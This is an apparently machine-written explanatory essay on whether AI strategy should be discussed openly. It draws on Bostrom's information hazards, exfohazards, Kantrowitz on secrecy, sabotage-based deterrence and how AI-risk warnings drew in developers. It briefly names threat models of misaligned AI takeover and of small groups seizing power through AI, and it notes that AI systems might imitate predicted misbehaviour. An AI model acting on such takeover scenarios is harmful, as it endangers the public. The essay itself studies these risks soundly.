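# Open Discussion of AI Strategy and Information Hazards: General Norms or Case-by-Case Judgement

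## What AI strategy, open discussion and information hazards are

AI strategy is the study of how artificial intelligence will develop and what governments, companies and researchers should do about it. People who work on it disagree about how much of their thinking to do in public. One side holds that decisions about AI affect everybody, so the public needs to understand them, and anyone who withholds an idea should have a specific reason. The other side holds that some ideas do harm once they spread, and that it is sometimes impossible to explain why an idea is dangerous without revealing it. This disagreement is itself a question of AI strategy. The *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, lists "how open should AI research be?" alongside how to avoid an arms race and how to distribute the benefits of advanced AI.

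### AI strategy and technical research

Forecasting is a large part of the field. An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and other plans depend on it. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview for newcomers, points out that slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) is close. If transformative AI is very far off, the whole subject probably deserves less effort.

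Other work recommends a course of action. A proposal for slowing development might have states agree to monitor the largest training runs (the computations that produce new AI models) and jointly halt them if the danger looked too great. AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy* lists the kinds of action that can make up such plans. A laboratory can deploy or withhold a system, pursue or avoid a line of capabilities, and make contracts with other actors.

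Strategists also ask who might misuse advanced AI. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues name three severe risks that a strategy should address: takeover by misaligned AI systems, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Analysing the last risk properly requires saying which groups could seize power, with access to which systems, and how.

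Technical researchers study how to build AI systems or make them behave safely. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI strategy careers* describes strategy as the first step in a separate process, in which strategists work out high-level goals, policy developers turn those goals into detailed proposals, and advocates try to persuade decision makers to adopt them. The debate about openness in AI strategy also differs from the debate about whether companies should release their models and code, because releasing those means releasing working technology, while publishing an essay about when powerful AI will arrive does not.

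AI strategy work usually contains no capability insights, meaning knowledge that helps someone build more powerful AI. But forecasts of technical advances count as strategy work, and a forecaster who has thought hard about which methods will succeed may hold such an insight.

A researcher might expect powerful AI within five years, much sooner than most of her colleagues do, partly because she believes two known techniques, X and Y, will combine well. As far as she knows, nobody has tried combining them. She could publish only her predicted date. She could also give her general reasons, that progress on several problems has been faster than she expected and none of the remaining obstacles looks hard to her. Or she could publish the combination itself. If she gives only the date, readers can do little except decide whether to trust her, and in 2019 people in the field quarrelled over forecasters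 in roughly that position. If she adds her general reasons, readers can dispute them. If she publishes the combination, readers can test her claim, but they can also build the system themselves.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for her problem. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when that information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the hazard is a risk, the harm may never happen. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, says that writing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe.

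Convergence Analysis also proposes a weaker term, "potential information hazard", for cases where nobody has a specific reason to suspect harm but people think the possibility is worth bearing in mind. Without this distinction, nearly everything would count as an information hazard, including all biological research. The same caution applies to AI timelines, so anyone who calls a forecast hazardous should be able to explain how the predicted date could lead to harm.

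Showing that information is hazardous does not settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom says he is cataloguing harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits. In many cases, he thinks, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and because ignorance has dangers of its own. Where a response does make sense, there are alternatives to suppression. People can put less effort into discovering certain kinds of information, and where the harm comes from partial information, the remedy may be to supply more of it. The researcher's date, for example, might alarm people less if it were published with the reasons for it.

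### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form in which the information is transferred. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file for a dangerous model can run it without paying to train it. Writing on AI strategy rarely contains such data.

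An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. "X and Y will combine well" is an idea hazard if it is true and the result would be dangerous, because a well-equipped laboratory could work out the rest. Proof that something can be done is also informative. If the researcher reported only that she had seen a combination of two familiar methods work, without naming them, other laboratories would learn that the search was worth funding.

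An attention hazard is a risk that comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already "known". Someone who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods and does not know which is best. Bostrom observes that if defenders concentrate their public discussion on viral attacks, they signal that viruses are a promising place to look. An analysis of who might misuse advanced AI could have the same effect if it ranked ten ways for a small group to seize power and marked the one with the weakest defences, even if every step came from published work. The fact that information is already public is therefore only a partial defence of publishing it again. A tenth mention of a familiar idea may add very little risk, but somebody has to estimate how much.

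Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom recalls *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If the researcher announces that she has a dangerous insight but won't say what it is, her readers learn that there is something to find.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects, and some of these types apply directly to AI. If publishing X and Y helped a careless company overtake a careful one, the careful company would suffer a competitiveness hazard. If publication brought dangerous systems closer, that would be a development hazard, regardless of who built them or whether a rivalry already existed. A norm hazard arises when information upsets the expectations that sustain a good social norm. For example, a true report that several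 laboratories had cut back their safety tests might persuade the rest to do the same. Bostrom also applies this type to secrecy. He suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry is that convenient exceptions would endanger fragile norms of truth-seeking.

### Exfohazards, falsehoods, trade secrets and embarrassing facts

Writers on AI safety forums often use a narrower word, "exfohazard". *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines it as information that is not dangerous for individuals to know but becomes dangerous if it is widely known, and gives AI capability insights as the chief example. The term leaves out information hazards that hurt only the person who learns something, such as a film spoiler. Convergence Analysis complains that some people use "information hazard" for that group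 alone. This misreads Bostrom and would exclude X and Y, because the researcher is no worse off for having had the idea.

Some people use "exfohazard" more loosely. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* defines it as "information that should not be leaked". It makes no sense to ask whether an exfohazard in this sense should be made public, because the answer is part of the definition. The question stays open if the term is defined by the information's effects.

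Bostrom's term covers only true information. A fabricated story that a laboratory has lost control of its systems could start a panic, but it would be misinformation, not an information hazard. This distinction is hard to apply in AI strategy because nobody yet knows whether many of the field's claims are true. If X and Y turn out not to combine, the researcher's idea was never an information hazard in the strict sense, but she has to decide whether to share it before anyone has run the experiment. The best she can do is estimate how likely the idea is to be right and how bad the consequences would be if it were.

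Trade secrets are harder to separate, because Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes their loss as an intellectual property hazard. He has in mind harm to the firm that owned the secret, while the dispute about AI strategy concerns harm to people at large. The same fact can raise both worries. A company that found out that X and Y work would have a commercial motive to keep quiet and possibly a public-spirited one too, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive it acted on.

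Embarrassing facts, which the typology also lists, are a similar case. If a laboratory's safety tests went badly, publishing the results would hurt the laboratory but might protect everyone else. Bostrom warns that policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings need protection from scrutiny. But fear of embarrassment can also harm other people. He cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings.

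### Degrees of openness

That finding is a reason to ask how public a discussion is, and to expect answers between "public" and "secret". In a private conversation, the speaker chooses the listener and can ask them not to repeat what was said. Much AI strategy is discussed this way. AI Safety Fundamentals reports that much of the field's thinking is unpublished, and passes on the advice that newcomers should talk the issues through with "veterans", which only helps people who can get a meeting with one.

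A circulated draft goes to chosen readers, who can object in writing and can also forward the file. A public post is available to anyone interested enough to read it. "Open discussion" in this debate means the openness of a public post. A person can favour that without wanting a publicity campaign, which seeks out journalists, politicians and others who were not looking for the idea. The difference matters most for attention hazards, because a newspaper interview puts a claim in front of far more people than a long technical post that only a few specialists finish.

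*My Mental Model of Infohazards* disputes the intermediate degrees, arguing that a secret is stable only if zero people know it, or one person, or everyone. This may well be right about what lasts, in which case a circulated draft would eventually become public. But the delay can be worth having if it gives other people time to prepare. The Alignment Forum post on exfohazards tentatively suggests treating secrets as delays, so that someone told an idea they would have found alone a week later would be obliged to keep it secret for a week.

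A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* suspects that very few access controls on a discussion site would stop a determined government. If so, a restricted forum would mostly shut out amateurs while letting in the intelligence services of rival states. The commenter admits this is a hunch, but it suggests that anyone who restricts an audience should say whom they mean to exclude.

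The researcher can decide separately how openly to share each thing she knows. She might post the date publicly, put her general reasons in a draft for twenty colleagues, and mention X and Y to one person she trusts.

### Defaults, norms and case-by-case judgement

Her choice raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is what the default should be when nobody has offered a particular reason for or against disclosure. A presumption of openness is the view that people should discuss AI strategy in public unless a specific reason outweighs doing so. The second question is whether to settle the exceptions by norms or by case-by-case judgement. Someone with a strong presumption of openness can still keep a short, strict list of things never to publish, and someone who starts from caution can still want to weigh every disclosure separately.

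A norm here is a rule or procedure that people fix in advance for a whole class of disclosures. Substantive norms, such as "never publish an untried way of combining known methods", determine the outcome. Procedural norms, such as "ask three people first", determine who looks at the case and leave the verdict to them. Case-by-case judgement means weighing the benefits and harms of each disclosure when it comes up. The two overlap, because a procedural norm can require the author to ask three people who then use their own judgement.

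Real proposals tend to need qualifications. The Alignment Forum post asks researchers not to pass on anything that a colleague has told them is an exfohazard, even if they find the colleague's view of AI risk absurd. Taken literally, this would let a stranger forbid all mention of birds by declaring them dangerous. The rule therefore lets people speak freely about anything they already knew or later discover through their own research.

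Under the rule against untried combinations, the researcher would keep X and Y to herself but could still publish the date and most of her general reasons. If she had to ask three people first, she would need to find three she could safely tell about the combination, and telling them would already be a disclosure. If she decided alone, she would have to weigh what readers would learn from her evidence against the chance that one of them would build the system. She also wouldn't know how many others had had the same idea. Any one of them could release it by misjudging the risk, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

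## The argument for discussing AI strategy in public

In 2019, during a dispute over AI timelines, one defender of openness argued that anyone who thinks about AI strategy must want the public's beliefs about it to get better, get worse, or stay exactly as good as they are. On this argument, people who want those beliefs to get better should hold discussions in public, because some discussions will do harm but the good will outweigh it. People who want them to get worse need a good argument for that. If they don't have one, the public has reason to think they are not acting in its interest and are probably acting against it.

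The conclusion supports posting an essay, but not running a publicity campaign, and it leaves room for secrecy about the technical details of dangerous technology. The researcher who believes that techniques X and Y will combine well could keep the combination to herself and still owe her readers her views on what governments should do. The defender also allowed that good public arguments might one day show that certain strategic topics should be discussed privately, but claimed that this had not happened yet.

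### Better, worse or unchanged

The argument includes no response to people who want public beliefs about AI to stay as they are, but their position is hard to defend. Nobody chose the public's present level of understanding, so it is unlikely to be the best one. Beliefs also shift whenever a company releases a striking new system, so strategists can't keep them unchanged by staying silent.

A bigger problem is that the three options put all beliefs about AI strategy on a single scale. The researcher may want the public to understand that powerful AI could arrive within five years and that governments are unprepared for it. She may also want nobody to learn which of ten ways to seize power has the weakest defences. She can honestly say she wants better public beliefs and still withhold some information. A defender of openness can accept this, since a presumption allows exceptions, but then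 the argument no longer shows that any particular exception is wrong.

Two reasons were given in 2019 for thinking that better beliefs are good. The first was that people do stupid things because they have bad strategic beliefs. For example, a government that wrongly thinks a rival is months from a decisive system might abandon its safety tests to catch up. The second was that people get frightened when they don't know each other's plans. Such ignorance can lead to needless arms races and pre-emptive attacks, and countries often spy on each other to reduce it.

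Both reasons are plausible when the people concerned mean well. They are much weaker when someone means harm, because accurate beliefs make that person more effective. And if it is true that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate everyone else, believing it can make racing look sensible. The reasons are good enough to set a default of open discussion, but similar reasons favour public understanding of almost any subject, so specific evidence that a topic is dangerous could override them.

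### From better beliefs to more discussion

Even if better beliefs about AI strategy are good, more public discussion of it may not be. The argument for more discussion also requires good discussions to outweigh bad ones, and whether they do depends on how bad the worst one is.

Suppose people hold ten public discussions of AI strategy in a year. Nine do 1 unit of good each, and the tenth does 5 units of harm by giving a careless company an idea it can use. The total is +4, so the defender of openness is right. If the tenth does 20 units of harm instead, the total is −11, even though nine of the discussions were beneficial. Anyone who expects the harms of AI to include catastrophes therefore has to consider the size of the harms as well as the number of beneficial discussions.

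The ten discussions also show that openness should be compared with case-by-case judgement rather than total secrecy. In the first version, a person who could spot the harmful discussion and stop only that one would get +9, which beats publishing everything. Defenders of openness need to explain why people can't do this, and a decent answer is that cautious people tend to stop too much. If the field suppressed five harmless discussions to prevent the harmful one, it would be left with +4, the same as if it had published all ten. So a strong presumption of openness makes sense if people are bad at telling which ideas are dangerous and if the worst idea is not too dangerous. Both are empirical questions, and the 2019 argument contains no evidence on either.

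Some discussions don't improve beliefs. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that timelines don't "pay rent for all the oxygen they take up". It argues that talk of timelines frightens newcomers without helping them act, and that some people who planned around the median forecast would have done better knowing 90% less about it. It adds that anyone who changes plans whenever a new model appears should look for a plan that depends less on the date. This is one writer's impression, and the 90% is a figure of speech. The complaint is also about too much talk, which could waste people's attention just as easily in a private document as in public.

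People who discuss AI strategy also have reasons to exaggerate. Companies attract investors by promising powerful AI soon. Think tanks and universities sell advice, which is more valuable when a technology brings great opportunities and great risks. Public discussion spreads these distortions to more people, but they also occur in private discussion, where fewer outsiders can object.

A public record makes mistakes easier to find, but it may not get them corrected much sooner. One sceptic from the 2019 quarrel returned to the thread six years later and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. The original opinion was public, so anyone could see that it had been wrong. But six years of AI progress seem to have changed the sceptic's mind, rather than anything the other participants said.

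### Four costs of keeping quiet

A more practical argument in the same dispute, addressed to forecasters who kept their reasons private, was that having little good public debate about timelines had four drawbacks.

The first problem with keeping AI strategy private is that mistakes go uncorrected. Safety researchers choose projects partly by when they expect powerful AI, so a mistaken forecast leads them to do less relevant work. Reasoning that nobody has written down and exposed to criticism is more likely to be wrong. One person arguing for privacy accepted that this also makes publishing it less likely to cause harm, because a false idea won't help anyone build anything.

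Let *p* be the probability that X and Y combine well, *H* the harm if they do and the researcher publishes, and *C* the value of having readers catch her mistake if they don't. Ignoring everything else, she should publish when (1 − *p*)*C* is greater than *pH*. If *p* is 10% and *H* is five times *C*, she should publish, because 0.9*C* is greater than 0.5*C*. If *H* is a hundred times *C*, she should not, because *pH* is then 10*C*. The general unreliability of forecasts is therefore a good reason to publish ideas whose worst outcome is moderate, but a poor reason to publish those whose worst outcome is a disaster.

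She could also get a correction without publishing. A colleague she trusts may know that somebody tried the combination last year and it failed. Private discussion is much better than none, and by keeping to it she loses only the corrections that her chosen readers would miss. That loss may still be large, because she will tend to choose people who think as she does.

The second problem with keeping reasoning private is that people duplicate work. When forecasters publish dates without reasons, everyone else has to reconstruct the arguments, guess why other people disagree and decide whom to trust. Twenty people may each spend a month rediscovering the same consideration. Circulating a draft privately solves this for the people who receive it, but newcomers usually aren't sent one.

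Third, it becomes harder to build common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose five laboratories each privately believe that they should slow down, and each would do so if it expected the others to follow. They might still all carry on at full speed. Telling each laboratory separately that slowing down is wise wouldn't help, because each already thinks so. But a public statement that all five can see the others reading might lead each to expect the others to follow. Private discussion does less to reduce this cost than the other three.

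Finally, secrecy damages the field's credibility. Outside observers, including other AI researchers, have little reason to respect safety researchers who announce alarming conclusions but won't explain how they reached them. Safety researchers need that respect if they want a laboratory to change its plans.

The critic who listed these drawbacks also proposed a compromise. A forecaster could publish her whole probability distribution, say what share of her reasoning rests on technical views she won't reveal, and publish the rest of her reasoning, such as how long comparable technologies took to develop. If she wrote that 60% of her confidence came from views she was keeping private, readers could evaluate the other 40%, and those who distrust private evidence could discount her forecast accordingly. The compromise recovers part of each of the four benefits, but a high percentage is itself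 a hint to competitors.

To support this, the critic pointed to recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system might improve its own design and then use the improvement to make further ones. About two decades earlier, people worried about AI could have kept quiet about it to avoid giving AI developers the idea. The critic thought they were clearly right to publish. Publishing certainly allowed a field of safety research to form around the idea, but nobody knows what developers would have done if it hadn't been published, so "clearly" is too strong.

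### The dilemma about public strategy work

Another exchange in 2019 concerned whether strategists should set up a public forum. A would-be participant had heard that a fair amount of strategy discussion was happening in private documents at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He could try to join those discussions, press for them to become more public, or help to start a parallel public discussion. He leaned towards the last because he thought different ways of organising research have different blind spots. Bitcoin and updateless decision theory (a theory of rational choice) both came out of informal online discussions rather than universities, companies or governments.

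An objector replied that public strategy work will run into information hazards if it is good and confuse people if it is bad. The objector concluded that its expected value is probably negative either way, and that prudent funders should not pay for it.

The weak point is the claim that good work runs into hazards. Work can run into a hazard and still do more good than harm, and much strategy work has nothing to do with outwitting an opponent. One reply gave two examples of valuable public work: Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services rather than a single agent, and *The Unilateralist's Curse*, which introduced the problem of that name. Neither seems likely to have done enough harm to outweigh its usefulness.

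The objector had a good response. Neither work had come out of a public discussion. A small group can think in private, remove whatever is dangerous and publish the rest, which gives the public most of the benefit. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop, fits this pattern. One reader reports that many dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, commented on private drafts over dozens of revisions before its release in 2025. Review on that scale catches a lot of errors. But the authors still chose, or at least could choose, who commented, and a stranger with a decisive objection had to wait for publication to raise it.

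Other replies were about feasibility. Some participants suggested sending hazardous material to a draft-sharing network and keeping the rest public. Kristoffersson, a strategy researcher at Convergence Analysis, thought that "just 10 people" could sustain a lively discussion if they were active enough. When someone remarked that professional strategists rarely took part in public forums, he guessed that this was largely due to "incentives, perceived gain, and habits". People at a large institute already had colleagues to give them quick feedback.

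If he was right, some of the field's work stays private for reasons unrelated to danger. A strategist may show a draft only to the person at the next desk because she has no reason to post it, rather than because she has judged it too hazardous. Outsiders can easily mistake this for a considered policy. A presumption of openness would at least make her ask whether she has a reason to keep the draft private.

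### Openness about goals, safety, code and capabilities

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness. An AI developer can be open about its source code, its scientific ideas, its safety techniques, its systems' capabilities, or its own goals, and to a different degree about each. Bostrom judges these forms by their effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good.

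Bostrom's main worry about sharing code and scientific ideas is that it makes the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose a working control method takes six months to install after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by someone less careful. The same applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Openness could also speed up AI development in general, but Bostrom expects that effect to be modest.

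One benefit of a closer race is that a small group is less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom grants this, but concludes that the political effects look negative overall if the aim is to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). The more independent powers there are, the harder it is for them to agree on anything, including a ban on some future weapon that is cheap to use and expensive to defend against.

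The case for openness is strongest for safety techniques, where Bostrom calls it "unambiguously good" so long as it doesn't reveal too much else. One of his reasons is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because a safety flaw, unlike a failure to do a task, can stay hidden until it matters. Outside critics are therefore more useful for checking safety than for improving performance. He also thinks outsiders are more likely to work on safety because they share in the public benefit and have less to gain from a particular company's success.

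He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. Such openness helps projects whose aims many people can support. A competitor that believes it would still benefit if a rival won has less reason to cut corners to beat that rival.

Openness about AI capabilities and expected progress helps society prepare and makes it easier for governments to step in, but it may intensify the race to develop AI. Bostrom also describes a disagreement about who should take part in the discussion. Technocrats may fear that a wide public debate will produce more anger than understanding, and point to Europe's arguments over genetically modified crops. Supporters of direct democracy reply that programmers, chief executives and officials should not decide such important matters alone.

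Under this scheme, the researcher's three disclosures fall into different groups. X and Y belong with scientific ideas, where the danger of a closer race is greatest. A proposal for how laboratories should test their systems belongs with safety techniques. Her predicted date is an expectation about progress, so it falls in the mixed group. In the 2019 argument, timelines are part of strategy, and strategy is safe to discuss. Bostrom's analysis only partly supports this.

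Bostrom's argument needs some adjustment before it is applied to essays, because he was writing about developers disclosing their own work, not about outside strategists. He also called his conclusions tentative. One of them is that openness about science has little downside while advanced AI is reasonably far off, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. The assumption that advanced AI is far off was easier to defend in 2017 than it is now.

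### Kantrowitz on secrecy and corruption

An argument older than Bostrom's concerns the effects of secrecy on the people who practise it, rather than the effects of disclosure on everyone else. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, defends the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz defines openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He accepts that openness also helps a country's enemies, but argues that in a long peacetime rivalry it helps the open country more.

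His explanation rests on how people correct mistakes. People fix ordinary errors, which embarrass nobody important, but powerful people want to keep "cherished" errors because their money or reputation depends on them. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, critics can appeal only to people inside, and the stronger faction wins, whatever the technical merits. Secrecy also hurts new ideas, because an inventor whose superiors reject an idea usually has to win support outside the hierarchy.

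Kantrowitz thought the damage from secrecy grows over time. Once officials see colleagues using secrecy to hide failures and get promoted, they learn that it works and is safe, and the habit spreads until nobody enforces the rules against it. He thought secret research succeeded in the Second World War because the wartime organisations were too new for this to have happened, and their members brought the standards of open science with them. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

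An institute working on AI strategy might raise money for years on the strength of a forecast and then find evidence against it. If its reasoning is public, a graduate student elsewhere can point out the problem. Otherwise, the people best placed to notice the problem have a reason to overlook it, because their salaries depend on the forecast.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Kantrowitz gives few examples and cites very little, and he admits that researchers like himself are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without becoming corrupt. Competition may keep them honest, but if so, secrecy alone doesn't cause corruption. Secret work has also had some notable successes. America's National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking codes, years before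 it appeared in public research. The agency was decades old by then, so its success can't be explained by its being new and temporary.

Most of this disagreement is about whether the harm from secrecy stays constant or grows over time. The benefits might outweigh a constant harm indefinitely, but if the harm grows, every secret institution eventually reaches a point where it should be open, and early successes will tempt its leaders to keep it secret for too long. Defence contractors and military research agencies don't look obviously worse in the 1980s, after thirty years of secret work, than in the 1950s. This is only weak evidence against inevitable decline, because their budgets also changed and outsiders see only part of what they do.

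Kantrowitz's remedy may be more useful than his theory of decline. He proposed unclassified research programmes that would run alongside the secret ones without access to them. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Its success depended on whether defenders could tell warheads from decoys. The design of a particular decoy had to stay secret, but open research on the underlying science would let the public judge whether the plan could work.

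Kantrowitz also used an objection from the National Security Agency to support his case. The agency had complained that a handful of mathematicians doing open research on codes might reveal to other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that this implied a small open group could find things that large secret organisations in those countries had missed. The same might well be true of the American agency.

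The parallel public discussion of AI strategy that people considered in 2019 has the same design. Its participants could reach their own conclusions from published material, without anyone's private documents, and a private group could compare those conclusions with its own. The agency's complaint still needs an answer, because an open group that can find a private group's mistakes may also come up with the same dangerous ideas.

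### Plans that work only if others know them

Some strategies work only if other people know about them, so there is little reason to consider keeping them secret. One example is Bostrom's hope that developers might share the benefits of advanced AI. A company that privately intends to share gives its rivals no reason to slow down. Rivals also have to believe the promise, and Bostrom notes that a developer that is open now but can close whenever it likes has not made a credible commitment.

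Deterrence is the harsher version. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed one form of it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The state might start with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each state expects to be sabotaged, none has much to gain by trying.

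A secret policy of sabotage could still destroy a project, but it could not discourage anyone from starting one. States therefore have to tell each other roughly what would provoke an attack. They don't have to say how they would carry it out, and if they revealed which weakness they meant to exploit, the target would soon repair it.

Sceptics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work once everyone knew about it. An AI project might approach the threshold through better algorithms, which satellites cannot see, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. Governments may also disagree about where the threshold is. A state that expects sabotage could hide its data centres or hurry to finish before anyone attacks, and a rival that cannot tell how far the project has got could attack too early. These are objections to the strategy, not to discussing it, and if they are right, it is better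 for governments to read them before adopting the policy.

The Soviet Union paid for a copy of the Space Shuttle because it couldn't make sense of America's reasons for building the original and had to guess. The United States said the Shuttle would save money, but the figures clearly didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were being rational, inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built their own to be ready when they found out what it was. People usually tell this story as a warning that a strategy can reveal the technical facts behind it, and the Soviets might have worked out the secret use if there had been one.

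None of these cases requires everyone to know everything. Deterrence requires the rival government to understand the threat, which a private diplomatic channel could be enough to convey. A promise to share the benefits of AI with the whole world has a much larger audience, as does a proposal that needs the support of voters or dozens of companies.

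## How discussing AI strategy could cause harm

People who worry about open discussion of AI strategy have described at least five ways it could do harm. A reader might work out a technical secret from a published plan, or learn how to do something dangerous from a warning about it. Warnings might also inspire people to build dangerous systems, talk of an AI race might lead governments to start competing, and AI systems that learn from the discussion might imitate the behaviour it predicts.

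### Plans that reveal technical beliefs

If a strategist puts biosecurity ahead of everything else, readers can infer that she thinks biology is more dangerous than other sciences, then ask what she knows that they don't. One participant in the 2019 dispute over timelines gave this kind of inference as the main reason for keeping strategy secret as well as technical ideas.

The researcher could reveal X and Y in this way without claiming to have an insight. Suppose AI developers know 100 techniques, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. If she publishes only her predicted date, a competitor learns almost nothing about which pair to try. If she proposes that governments license anyone who combines two techniques from a certain family of ten, only 45 pairs are left, and a large company could test them all. The more precise her policy, the more it reveals, and regulators often need precise policies.

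The usual example is the Soviet copy of the Space Shuttle, though its history is more complicated than the version people told in 2019. Some Soviet analysts did suspect that the American shuttle had a military purpose, and researchers at Moscow's Institute of Applied Mathematics studied whether an orbiter could dip into the atmosphere over Moscow and drop a nuclear bomb. In 1976 the Soviet government approved its own shuttle, later named Buran, which flew once, without a crew, in 1988.

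However, the Shuttle's military role was not much of a secret. The US Air Force had helped set the size of its cargo bay and the distance it could glide to either side of its path, and planned to launch it from California into orbits over the poles. Soviet planners could therefore reason from the vehicle itself as well as from an unconvincing budget. They also wanted to match whatever the Americans had, which would have been a motive even if they hadn't suspected a hidden use. The episode is decent evidence that governments try to infer a rival's secrets from its plans, but since there was no orbital bomber to discover, it is poor evidence that they succeed.

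The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did make a correct inference of this kind in 1942. He noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter may not have changed much. The example is also awkward for defenders of secrecy, because Flyorov drew his conclusion from the lack of publications.

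A plan is most likely to reveal a technical insight when readers believe the planner has one, can't think of a more ordinary explanation for the plan, and have few technical possibilities to check. Most AI strategy leaves readers with far too many possibilities. A forecast of powerful AI within five years is compatible with dozens of research programmes, and a proposal to monitor large training runs reveals only a belief that computing power matters, which every leading laboratory already holds. A strategist who has an insight can often protect it by proposing a broader rule, but that rule will also burden people whose work is harmless.

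### Warnings that attract builders

Persuading people that advanced AI is dangerous usually requires persuading them that it is possible and would be extremely powerful. Some readers will accept only that it is possible and powerful, and will want to build it. Others will also accept that it is dangerous, and will decide to build it themselves before someone less careful does.

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known people warning that such AI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding, and being critical in the decision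 to start OpenAI. A forum thread, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, links to the post as an example. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, so his post is weak evidence by itself.

The evidence about DeepMind is better. Peter Thiel, its first major investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, a leading funder of work on AI risk, also invested early.

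In May 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. A few months earlier, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. So at least one founder had read the warnings, believed them, and gave them as a reason to start a company. But Musk was rich and known to be frightened of AI, which is a reason to treat the motive Altman gave him with some caution.

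*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* also includes a weaker claim, that the blogger Scott Alexander influenced several leading companies. The evidence is a social media post that calls his *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay about how competition drives people towards outcomes nobody wants, "the blog post I think about most often". This doesn't show that the essay led anyone to found a company.

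Even the good evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings. Google had its own deep learning group by 2011. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, which attracted money from companies with no particular interest in AI risk. Somebody would very probably have built large AI systems anyway. The warnings may have brought those systems forward by a few months or by several years, and also changed who built them. Some of the people the warnings attracted went to work on safety, often inside the companies building the systems. If the alternative was a similar technology built slightly later by people who had never thought about the danger, the warnings may have done more good than harm. But they also seem to have increased the number of competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and Anthropic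 is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Altman's email suggests that warnings are most likely to attract builders when they make the technology seem unstoppable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that AGI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling, because people who hold it see little point in staying out of the race. A writer who says that AI is dangerous and that governments could halt its development gives an ambitious reader less reason to start an AI company.

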